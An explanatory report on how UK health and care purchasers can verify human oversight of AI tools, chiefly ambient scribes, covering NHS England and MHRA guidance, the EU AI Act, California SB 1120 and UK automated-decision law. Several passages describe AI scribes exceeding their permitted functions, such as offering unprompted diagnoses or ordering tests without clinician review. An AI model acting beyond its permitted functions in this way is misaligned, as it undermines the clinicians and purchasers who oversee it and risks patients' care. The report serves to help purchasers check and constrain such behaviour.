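# Verifying human oversight of AI when health and social care bodies buy it

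## What does a purchaser have to verify, and what has already been checked?

Hospitals, community health services, councils and care homes buy software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, draft records, sort referrals and warn of falls. Under laws and official guidance, people must oversee such software when it affects someone's care. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, correct, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The purchaser has to find out whether those arrangements exist and whether they work. Regulators, certifying bodies and the supplier may have already checked some of this, so the purchaser also has to find out how much they have checked.

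The National Health Service (NHS) is quickly taking up ambient scribes, also called ambient voice technology, which record a conversation and draft notes from it. NHS England, the national body that leads the health service in England, lists what these products can do in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version: produce transcripts and summaries, draft referral and patient letters, attach clinical codes, fill in health records, and suggest tasks such as a referral. The newest ones run on large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots. NHS England warns that a user can unintentionally steer such a product beyond its purpose, for instance into giving feedback on a practitioner's performance. It also warns of errors, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

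A purchaser therefore needs to know whether the system keeps to its permitted functions and whether a named person can detect and correct its errors. A scribe that proposes a diagnosis has gone outside its permitted functions, even if the diagnosis is right and a clinician reads it carefully. If it drafts only letters, it has kept to those functions, even if a letter omits an allergy and nobody notices. Checking whether the system keeps to its functions requires someone to try to make it exceed them, while checking whether errors get caught requires someone to watch people review its work. The two checks overlap because the reviewer is often the last barrier against an out-of-scope output (any output or action outside the permitted functions, whether or not a user asked for it).

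### An invented purchase

Suppose a community health trust, which runs district nursing and therapy, and the local council, which arranges adult social care, jointly buy an ambient scribe. Nurses and therapists will use it on home visits, and social workers will use it when they assess someone's needs. The two bodies agree that it may transcribe conversations, summarise them and draft letters. It may not suggest diagnoses, assess eligibility for care, or write to a record without approval.

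The ban on diagnoses concerns a medical purpose, so device regulation may cover a scribe whose maker offers diagnoses. British device law does not list eligibility for care as a medical purpose, so the council can expect little help from the device regulator on eligibility. The approval rule depends on both software and people. It fails if the scribe can write to the record without going through the approver, or if the approver clicks without reading.

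### Intended purpose, permitted functions and risk class

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker states on the labelling, in the instructions or in promotional material, including websites and adverts. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), sets out this definition under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The intended purpose determines whether the product is a medical device and, if so, its risk class, which is I, IIa, IIb or III in rising order of risk. From class IIa upwards, an outside organisation must certify the device, an "approved body" for the British mark or a "notified body" for the European one. In class I, the maker can declare conformity itself. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from the MHRA's programme for testing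 regulation on AI devices, describes a scribe called TORTUS as a self-declared class I device.

The purchaser writes the permitted functions, a bounded list of what the system may take in, produce and do. This list is usually narrower than what the underlying model can do, and may be narrower than the maker's intended purpose. The MHRA accepts that a product built on generative AI may sometimes produce outputs outside its intended purpose, whether or not the user prompts them. It expects makers to design against this, but does not treat such an output as a new intended purpose in itself. A scribe that occasionally produces an unprompted diagnosis can therefore remain a transcription tool in law, so a purchaser cannot infer a product's behaviour from its legal status.

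MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) warns that an ambiguous statement of purpose makes it harder to gather clinical evidence and to monitor a device once it is in use. Ambiguity causes similar trouble in the purchaser's own list. A purchaser can test whether an AI scribe ever names a condition that no one in the room mentioned, but not whether it "supports clinical workflows".

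Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority, as the trust and the council would. English guidance mostly refers to manufacturers or suppliers on one side of the sale and adopters or deploying organisations on the other.

### Where the person stands

Suppliers often promise a "human in the loop", which can mean quite different arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves each output before it takes effect. The MHRA gives two examples of this: an AI scribe whose summary the clinician corrects before it is saved to the patient's record, and a product that drafts a discharge summary for the clinician to edit. This safeguard depends on reviewers catching errors as they read, so the purchaser needs to know how many they catch under a normal workload.

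In other cases, a person monitors a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. A night supervisor in a care home, for example, might watch a screen of alerts from movement sensors without approving any of them. The purchaser would have to check whether alerts arrive in time, whether the supervisor has the authority and means to stop the system, and which events never appear on the screen. None of the MHRA's nine worked examples for ambient voice products involves this kind of oversight.

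A system may also act without any person involved. The MHRA describes a software agent that saves its own transcripts to the record, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without a clinician's input. People can still audit such a system, but only after it has ordered the tests.

A small change of settings can move a product from one arrangement to another. If the invented scribe were set to file any draft that nobody had opened within a day, some of its notes would enter the record with no person involved, even though the model, supplier and contract were the same. A tender should therefore specify the arrangement required for each output.

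### What others have checked

How much a purchaser can rely on checks made under device regulation depends on the product's status. An approved or notified body has certified any device of class IIa or above for its stated purpose, but only the maker has vouched for a class I device. If the product is not a device, neither check applies, and the 2002 regulations do not require its maker to carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on safety information once the product is in use. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) has objected that the MHRA's approach leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts, whereas a regulated device framework would have shared it.

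NHS England also keeps a national list of scribe suppliers, who certify themselves. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts, describes the national checks as "preliminary completion checks", which confirm only that the documents are there. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* makes the local NHS organisation responsible for all assurance and decision-making.

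Most of those papers belong to three English instruments. DCB0129 is the clinical safety standard for suppliers of health IT. It requires them to manage clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, including a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting). DCB0160 places a matching duty on the organisation that deploys the system, which has to assess the risks in its own setting. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a form and a set of minimum standards covering clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The supplier completes the form and the purchaser assesses it. None of the five areas is specifically about human oversight or keeping a system within its permitted functions.

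According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of both safety standards (4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160) date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance, but recent legislation allows future versions to bind both those bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. All of them identified important gaps, including in AI governance, and participants consistently judged the current means of enforcing compliance insufficient. A public consultation followed, with a closing date of 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page. The body in charge may also change. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bill to abolish NHS England has reached the House of Lords.

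NHS England updated DTAC more recently, issuing a new form with a quarter fewer questions on 24 February 2026 and telling buyers and suppliers to stop using the old one from 6 April. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes the assessment as essential but not legally required. Its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* guidance says that councils should apply it when they buy technology for social care, but that some social care organisations lack the specialists to do so. Under the same guidance, if the trust leads a joint purchase, it assesses the scribe for both buyers, but the council is still responsible for making sure that the product meets the requirements. The council can take part in the trust's assessment or examine the documents itself.

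Two further checks take place once staff are using the scribe. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the independent regulator of health and social care providers in England, may look at whether a provider has deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and given them a way to report incidents. It inspects the service and does not certify the scribe. The professional using the scribe checks each draft. Before that, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* asks professionals to confirm that their organisation has approved the product.

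That leaves some checks that only the purchaser can make. No regulator, certifying body or inspector has a reason to test whether the hypothetical scribe stays away from eligibility for care, because the trust and the council made that rule themselves.

### From need to update

A purchaser starts by defining the need. Joshi and Cushnan (2020), in *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, ask buyers to explain why the problem calls for AI, and suggest a simpler tool if, among other things, nobody could test the model's outputs against evidence. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), written for central departments, recommend a problem statement over a detailed specification, so that suppliers can propose their own solutions. This advice conflicts slightly with a bounded list of functions, but a purchaser can follow both by leaving open how the scribe produces a letter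 and specifying what it must never produce.

Market engagement comes next, when the purchaser tells suppliers what it is considering and hears what they sell. NHS England distinguishes two markets, one for scribes from the supplier of an organisation's existing electronic record and one for add-ons from other firms. Two of the questions it suggests putting to suppliers closely match the invented purchase: does the interface show prompts that recommend treatment or next steps, and does the user have manual control over what goes into other systems? The answers are only claims at this point, but the trust and the council can use them to judge whether any product on sale could meet their list.

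Then the purchaser collects the supplier's DTAC form for the exact version on offer, the DCB0129 safety case and, if the product is a device, evidence of its registration with the MHRA. A clinical safety officer, a data protection officer and security and IT specialists should each examine their own part. The national registry also requires suppliers to build in safeguards that keep generated content within the intended use, so a purchaser can reasonably ask the supplier to demonstrate them.

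National guidance offers less on testing before purchase. Joshi and Cushnan expect the supplier to have run the model on past data that was not used to develop it, and want the results compared with current practice. NHS England tells purchasers to ask what evidence the supplier has on errors and omissions, including validation by the kinds of staff who will use the product. Both checks concern accuracy, so a product could pass them and still do things the purchaser has prohibited. Neither check measures how many of the product's mistakes the purchaser's own staff would catch.

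The contract determines what the purchaser may inspect later. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS trusts and regional bodies, NHS England and the MHRA expect boards to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in function, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Trusts have a direct interest in these rights because they cannot delegate their duty of care to patients. NHS England therefore warns that a claim may fall on the trust even where the supplier's software was at fault, though the trust could then pursue the supplier.

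A pilot tests the scribe with real staff and patients, and is often the first chance to see whether reviewers have time to review its output. NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months and requires a DTAC assessment for free trials as well as purchases. Before the pilot begins, the purchaser should have its own DCB0160 safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan.

Once the scribe is in live use, several parties share the checking. The professional reviews and approves each output before anyone relies on it for care. The purchaser audits records and incident reports, and NHS England wants it to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. If the scribe is a medical device, its manufacturer must run post-market surveillance and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and staff can report concerns through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

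An update can make earlier checks out of date. In 2020 the UK government's guidelines called for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision", because what an AI system does often becomes clear only in deployment. The MHRA expects makers to consider device law at every change to a scribe, because a product that began without a medical purpose can gain one as features are added. MHRA's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* requires a device to be reassessed whenever its intended purpose changes. The purchaser has to reassess any DTAC evidence that an upgrade alters. However, a supplier can also switch on a function that was always within the scribe's intended purpose but that the purchaser never permitted. The regulator then has no change of purpose to assess, and the trust and the council will learn of the function only if the contract requires the supplier to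 tell them or if they test the scribe again.

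## What does the law require human oversight to consist of?

Laws on human oversight differ in what they require. The EU AI Act requires makers of certain systems to build them so that a person can oversee them. A Californian law on health insurance goes further in one narrow area and requires a licensed clinician to make the decision. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra protection when a machine makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. A purchaser would look for working on-screen controls under the first law, the name and licence of whoever decided under the second, and a record of what the person added to the machine's output under the third. None of these laws specifies how many of a system's errors the person must catch.

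An English trust that buys an AI scribe for its own patients has no duties under the AI Act, but its supplier may. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers makers who sell in the EU, wherever they are established. A British firm that sells a diagnostic product in Ireland will have to prepare the Act's documents for its Irish customers, and an English buyer can reasonably ask for copies.

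### Building systems that people can oversee

*Article 14 Human Oversight* is the Act's main provision on the subject and applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker may build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. A product can therefore meet the Act while leaving much of the oversight work to the deployer, and a purchaser needs to know how much before it signs.

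The maker must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can monitor it and notice anomalies or unexpected performance. If the invented scribe does badly when two people talk at once, the nurses have to know that before they use it in a family's kitchen. A purchaser can check that the maker has provided this information and that the training covers it, but the clause does not require anyone to test whether the nurses have understood it.

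Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Act applies this requirement particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. A training slide or a line on the screen might satisfy this clause, but a nurse who knows what automation bias is might still approve a letter with the wrong dose at the end of a long shift.

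The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. For a fall-risk score, that might mean knowing what a score of 7 implies about a resident's chance of falling this month. For an AI scribe, it might mean clicking on a sentence and hearing the part of the recording it came from. The Act sets no error rate for judging whether they interpret the output correctly.

Overseers must be free, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is probably the easiest clause for a purchaser to test, because someone can discard a draft, type the note by hand and see whether the software allows it. Reversal needs a more demanding test, because a wrong letter may already have reached the patient's GP by the time anyone withdraws it.

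Lastly, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, bringing it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping is not always safe, however. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, has issued guidance on how the Act fits with medical device law (MDCG, 2025). It advises that a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation where this would put the patient at risk. In a care home, switching off a faulty fall detector is safe only if someone then watches the residents.

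Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not say how well anyone must exercise them. It does contain one requirement that an auditor could count, which is that at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Some exceptions apply for policing and border control. The article has no equivalent requirement for a scan, a triage score or a care assessment.

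MDCG's non-binding guidance treats human oversight as one way a device maker controls risk. Makers should first remove or reduce risk through safe design, then add protection such as alarms, and last give users safety information. Under that order of priority, an instruction telling clinicians to check every draft is about the weakest control a maker can offer. A purchaser who finds this instruction in the manual could ask why the maker did not prevent the error through design.

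According to the guidance, the Act also requires makers to validate high-risk devices for human oversight, which device law alone did not. Makers must test a device against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance, but the Act does not require them to measure the share of errors that a typical user catches. A purchaser can ask for the validation report and check for that figure, which will be missing if the maker tested only the software.

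### What makers must disclose and deployers must do

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with clear and complete instructions for use. These must state the intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and explain how to collect and store the system's logs. These instructions are probably the most useful thing the Act gives a purchaser, because the maker has to commit to details that a brochure could leave out. But the accuracy figures describe only the software, so the hospital still has to find out how many of the software's errors its staff would notice.

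Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that in a hospital the deployer is the institution, not the individual clinician. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) defines a "user" as the person operating the device and gives that person no regulatory duties, so Article 26 places duties on hospitals that device law does not.

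The hospital must follow the instructions for use, choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A junior nurse who needs a consultant's permission to ignore an alert lacks that authority, however well trained she is. The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

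Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own staff. It sets no ratio of overseers to systems, no limit on alerts per hour and no minimum time for reading a draft. A hospital that gave one trained nurse forty screens to watch would have trouble arguing that it had supported her, but an inspector could not point to a figure in the Act that it had breached. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These may show that a nurse approved a note four seconds after opening it, but the Act does not specify what to conclude from that.

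A weaker rule on training covers AI systems at every level of risk. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required makers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form. Training attendance records may show compliance with Article 4, but they are weak evidence of the competence that Article 26 requires.

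### Which health and care systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. Two entries matter most in health and care. The first covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. The second covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching ambulances, or triage emergency patients.

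The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The device classes follow MDCG guidance.

| System | High-risk in the EU? | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class I device, which the maker certifies itself | No, unless Annex III lists its use | Not applicable, or 2 December 2027 under Annex III |
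| Device of class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Device that a hospital makes for its own use | Not on the device route | Not applicable, or 2 December 2027 under Annex III |
| Software for deciding eligibility for public care services | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency call sorting or patient triage that is not a certified device | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

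Some emergency triage software will be both a certified device and an Annex III system. For conformity assessment, MDCG says that only the device route should apply, and the Omnibus also requires the device procedure for such products. This suggests that the 2028 date applies, but MDCG was writing about procedure, a year before the Omnibus set the dates, so a purchaser would be unwise to count on the extra eight months.

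An Annex III system can also fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption. The maker decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A firm whose software drafts care assessments for social workers might well describe the work as preparatory. A maker that attributes more of the real work to the human therefore has to do less under the Act to help that human. Device regulation creates a similar incentive, because clinician review can affect whether a product counts as a device.

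The council in the invented purchase has forbidden the use of its scribe to assess eligibility for care, which is a use listed in Annex III. If a council in the EU began using an ordinary transcription tool for that purpose, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the maker's duties, including those on design for oversight. The original maker would have to give the council documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. Under the Omnibus, however, the maker has no such obligation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Purchasers should expect suppliers' terms to include this restriction.

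Public bodies that deploy Annex III systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, and describe in it how they will implement the oversight measures. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office provides a template questionnaire, and deployers can refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. A purchaser could use the description of oversight measures to work out its staffing, because the description has to set out a process that someone will follow.

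### The delay and the dispute over medical devices

The Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 but changed when they start to apply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duties would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of standards and other support, but the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament preferred fixed dates.

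Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Official Journal text also cites delays to guidance and national authorities, and calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time. A maker that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support a law, is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. Without a finished standard on human oversight, each maker has to decide for itself what "appropriate and proportionate" means. Two makers of similar products may reach different answers, and a purchaser will find it hard to say that either is wrong.

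A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital group could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2029 and have no right to Article 13 instructions, because the tool first went on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whatever their age.

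MedTech Europe, the device industry's European trade association, had wanted makers to meet any AI requirements through device law alone. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says the AI Act adds complexity and paperwork without raising the standard of protection, and may delay patients' access to new technology.

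The Parliament largely agreed with it, and proposed moving device law into the part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The Council wanted both regimes to continue in parallel. Its position prevailed for medical devices, and only machinery law moved. The recitals of the law that the two institutions adopted justify keeping both regimes on the grounds that AI brings particular risks, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and that the Act complements product law by addressing them. MDCG notes more bluntly that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

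On human oversight, the industry's argument is stronger for device makers than for hospitals. Makers already have to design for safe use, reduce the risk of user error and explain a product's limitations, so their existing duties overlap with Articles 13 and 14. But if device law puts no duties on users, it has no counterpart to Article 26, and under device law alone no one would have to give a hospital's overseers the training or authority to do their job unless national law required it.

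The compromise keeps this distinction. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt further rules that can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products such as devices, where product law gives equivalent protection. These articles include the design and information duties but not Article 26. The revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 may bring a bigger change. Hogan Lovells expects that proposal, if enacted, to take devices out of most of the AI Act, and is unsure whether makers and users would still have a duty of oversight. It advises makers to design for the current requirements anyway.

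### Decisions that only a clinician may take

California's Senate Bill 1120 governs utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether treatment that a doctor has requested is medically necessary and therefore covered. The bill regulates who makes that decision much more than how the software works. The governor signed it on 28 September 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Its sponsor's office argued on a California State Senate page that an algorithm lacks full knowledge of a patient's history and needs, and can therefore produce wrong or biased decisions.

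Under *California SB 1120* (2024, in AGORA's unofficial copy of the law as enacted), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

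The prohibition does not mention approvals. Elsewhere, the law allows an insurer's ordinary staff to approve a request but only a clinician to refuse or change one. An insurer could plausibly argue that software may approve requests by itself, although the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians, which leaves some doubt. Treating approvals more leniently makes some sense, because a patient loses less from a mistaken approval than from a mistaken refusal.

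The law does allow software to advise, but the tool must take account of the individual's clinical information and must not rely solely on data about groups. It must not "supplant" the clinician's decision-making. The insurer must open the tool to inspection by state regulators, periodically review its performance to maximise accuracy and reliability, and ensure that it does not directly or indirectly harm the patient. No insurer could prove in advance that a tool will cause no harm, and the law does not set out a method for trying to do so.

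When an insurer refuses treatment, it must explain its clinical reasons and give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. An auditor could use these records to check a hundred refusals and establish fairly quickly whether a suitably licensed person was responsible for each one. A state official must examine compliance during periodic on-site surveys of health plans, and can impose penalties.

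Establishing what that person did would be much harder. A physician who agrees with the software after twenty minutes with the file would send the same letter as one who agrees after ten seconds. The law sets no minimum reading time, caseload cap or expected rate of disagreement with the tool. It does set deadlines: five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment, and 72 hours where the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. These protect patients from delay, but they also give a busy insurer a reason to hurry its reviewers.

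The trust and the council could draft a rule for their scribe in the same way. "Only a social worker may decide whether someone is eligible for care" is short, and people can enforce it without understanding the model. But the trust and the council would have to add their own rule on what the social worker must read before deciding, and a way to check that the social worker reads it.

### Meaningful involvement in automated decisions

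Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

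The UK inherited this rule, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced it with new articles. These came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The EU text does not define "solely", but under the UK text a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Clicking to approve a decision without reading anything should therefore not count as meaningful involvement.

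The Act does not define "meaningful". It names one factor that must be considered, which is how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The general rules and their law-enforcement counterpart, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), both contain this power. Ministers could eventually use it to give purchasers a firmer test, or to declare a fairly superficial review sufficient.

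The new rules relax the old ones less for health and care bodies than for most organisations. Pinsent Masons explains that organisations may now take many significant decisions by machine, provided that they let people make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. However, Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the general prohibition still applies to significant decisions that involve special category data, even partly. Health data falls into that category, and probably every decision about someone's care draws on it.

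The right to human intervention is also a poor substitute for oversight, because it helps only after a decision, and only if the person knows that a machine made it and has the energy to object. Someone waiting for home care after a stroke may have neither the knowledge nor the energy. A purchaser that wants errors caught before they affect people has to arrange for that separately.

These rules do not apply to many clinical tools, because a clinician takes the decision and the software only informs it. They can apply when the clinician does less. Suppose the scribe's maker offers the council a feature that reads the notes of a home visit and recommends whether the person qualifies for care. A social worker sees the recommendation and presses "accept". The restriction on automated decisions applies only if her involvement is not meaningful. In that case, the council has taken a solely automated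 decision using health data, which is unlawful unless one of the narrow exceptions covers it.

The council would want evidence that her involvement was real. It could record what she saw besides the recommendation, how long she spent on it, whether she had the authority to depart from it, and how often she did. The Act does not require any of these records or set thresholds for them. The last is the easiest to misread, because if social workers accept every recommendation, it could mean either that the software is very good or that nobody is checking them.

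## How does clinician review affect whether a product is regulated as a medical device?

A maker cannot keep a product out of medical device regulation just by having a clinician review its output. In Great Britain, the product's status depends on its intended purpose. The MHRA considers nine products in its July 2026 guidance on ambient voice technology. A clinician reviews the output of eight of them, and three of those eight are medical devices. The ninth, which acts without review, is also a medical device.

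| MHRA example | What the product does | Does a clinician review the output? | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | Yes, before it enters the record | No |
| 6 | Summarises a consultation and offers "insights", such as suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as example 2, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Saves its transcript to the record, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | No | Yes |
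| 9 | Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from the conversation and test results | Yes | Yes |

### How intended purpose decides the examples

Software is a medical device under British law if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Use in a hospital does not by itself make software a device. The MHRA does not treat software that summarises consultations as a device if its maker intends it only to document the conversation, even though the summary may well influence what the clinician does next. It takes the same view of software that reproduces a medical text on screen, because the software itself has no diagnostic purpose, even if a doctor uses the text to reach a diagnosis.

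The same summariser becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", even though the software and the clinician's review have not changed. A purchaser therefore has to read the supplier's website and sales slides as well as the manual, because a claim in any of them can change the product's status.

In the "insights" example, the MHRA treats the product as a device because users can ask it for suggested diagnoses and the sales material promotes the insights feature. The labelling describes the product as administrative, and users see an on-screen warning that the feature is not meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer, such as "this product is not for diagnosis", if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

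Much like the EU's device experts, the MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. It expects makers to deal with foreseeable misuse through design first and other protective measures second. A maker that wants its scribe to remain administrative should therefore stop it from producing diagnoses rather than rely on telling nurses to ignore them.

A clinician's review can involve very little, as with the product that suggests diagnoses from a conversation and test results. The software may give few or no reasons for its suggestions, and the MHRA says the maker intends the clinician to rely on them without reviewing the reasoning. If the screen shows only "probable heart failure", she can accept or reject the suggestion but cannot check how the software reached it. The MHRA does not say whether fuller reasons would change the product's status, but they probably would not, because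 the maker would still intend the software to suggest diagnoses.

Unlike an ordinary scribe, the product that orders tests makes clinical decisions and acts without review. None of the nine examples covers a scribe that files an ordinary summary unread but orders nothing. If intended purpose decides whether a product is a device, such a scribe is still a record-keeping tool. But all five of the MHRA's non-device examples include review, and its joint letter with NHS England describes the non-device products as ones whose output a clinician reviews. The MHRA has not said that a trust could set its scribe to file unopened drafts and remain outside device law.

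Some of the non-device examples have narrow limits. A scribe may suggest a clinical code for a condition someone named aloud, but not one deduced from what people implied. If a patient mentions her insulin and nobody says "diabetes", the scribe should not propose the code for diabetes. A scribe may also remind the clinician about potentially missing data, but NHS England wants suppliers to minimise the risk of users instructing it to identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if it is not a registered device. A reminder that the allergies field is empty seems safe under both documents, while a prompt that the nurse forgot to ask about chest pain is much closer to clinical advice.

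The invented scribe for the trust and the council transcribes, summarises and drafts letters, so it matches the non-device examples as long as its maker avoids medical claims. If the maker sells it with an insights button, it is probably a device even if the trust switches the button off, because its status depends on the maker's intended purpose. The guidance covers Great Britain only. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, so a supplier that sells there needs to check separately whether the product is a device under that law.

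If a product is a device, the purchaser also needs to know its class. Under the 2002 regulations, software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa or above, while most other software is in class I. The MHRA does not assign classes to its examples, but it says that software allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. A scribe that estimates the probability of a disease, for staff to rely on when they choose treatment, would be in class IIa. A plain summariser might be too, if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis. A clinician's involvement does not lower the class here, because the third criterion covers software that supports a clinician.

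### What changed in England

NHS England used to tell buyers nearly the opposite about summaries. *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, an account of the earlier guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, concluded that a scribe would be a medical device if it produced anything other than a verbatim transcript and professionals used the output for a medical purpose. The firm saw this as consistent with the MHRA's position on digital mental health products, which was that a consultation summariser was a device if its summaries went into the patient's record.

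Version 3 of NHS England's guidance leaves the question to the MHRA. It states that it does not determine which scribes are medical devices, and it requires MHRA registration only "as applicable". NHS England also tells purchasers to assess a product's status independently and not to rely on the supplier's declaration. That may be hard for a small provider. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on the scribes available to UK clinicians, starts from the premise that clinicians lack support for verifying a product's regulatory status.

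NHS England says it updated the section on regulation to match the MHRA, but a box in that section still contains the older approach. The box describes a plain transcript as "low functionality", because a qualified user can easily verify it, and generative summarising as "high functionality" that would probably make the product a device. A purchaser who read only the box would misclassify the MHRA's example 2. The MHRA's view should prevail, because the MHRA is the regulator and NHS England says it makes no determination of its own.

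The older approach took account of how hard the reviewer's job is. A nurse can check a transcript by comparing its words with the words spoken, but to check a summary she has to remember what the patient said and notice what is missing. The MHRA's test of intended purpose does not take this difference into account, and both products fall outside device law. A purchaser that wants to know whether its staff can review summaries properly will have to find out for itself.

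Lawyers and industry describe the change differently. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), another law firm's summary, presents the MHRA guidance as a clarification of existing law rather than a change of approach. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, calls device status for scribes a "cautionary, interim position" that the MHRA was right to keep under review. The regulations have not changed, but the practical change for suppliers was large because NHS England had made class I registration a condition of joining its national registry.

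The registry's current requirements are less clear than they should be. Suppliers apply through a public notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. In the version of 3 February 2026, NHS England required them to demonstrate class I registration and provide evidence of post-market surveillance. It dropped both items from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate when it republished the notice on 29 July, but the opening description still states that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". That wording was always misleading, because makers of class I devices declare their own conformity rather than being accredited.

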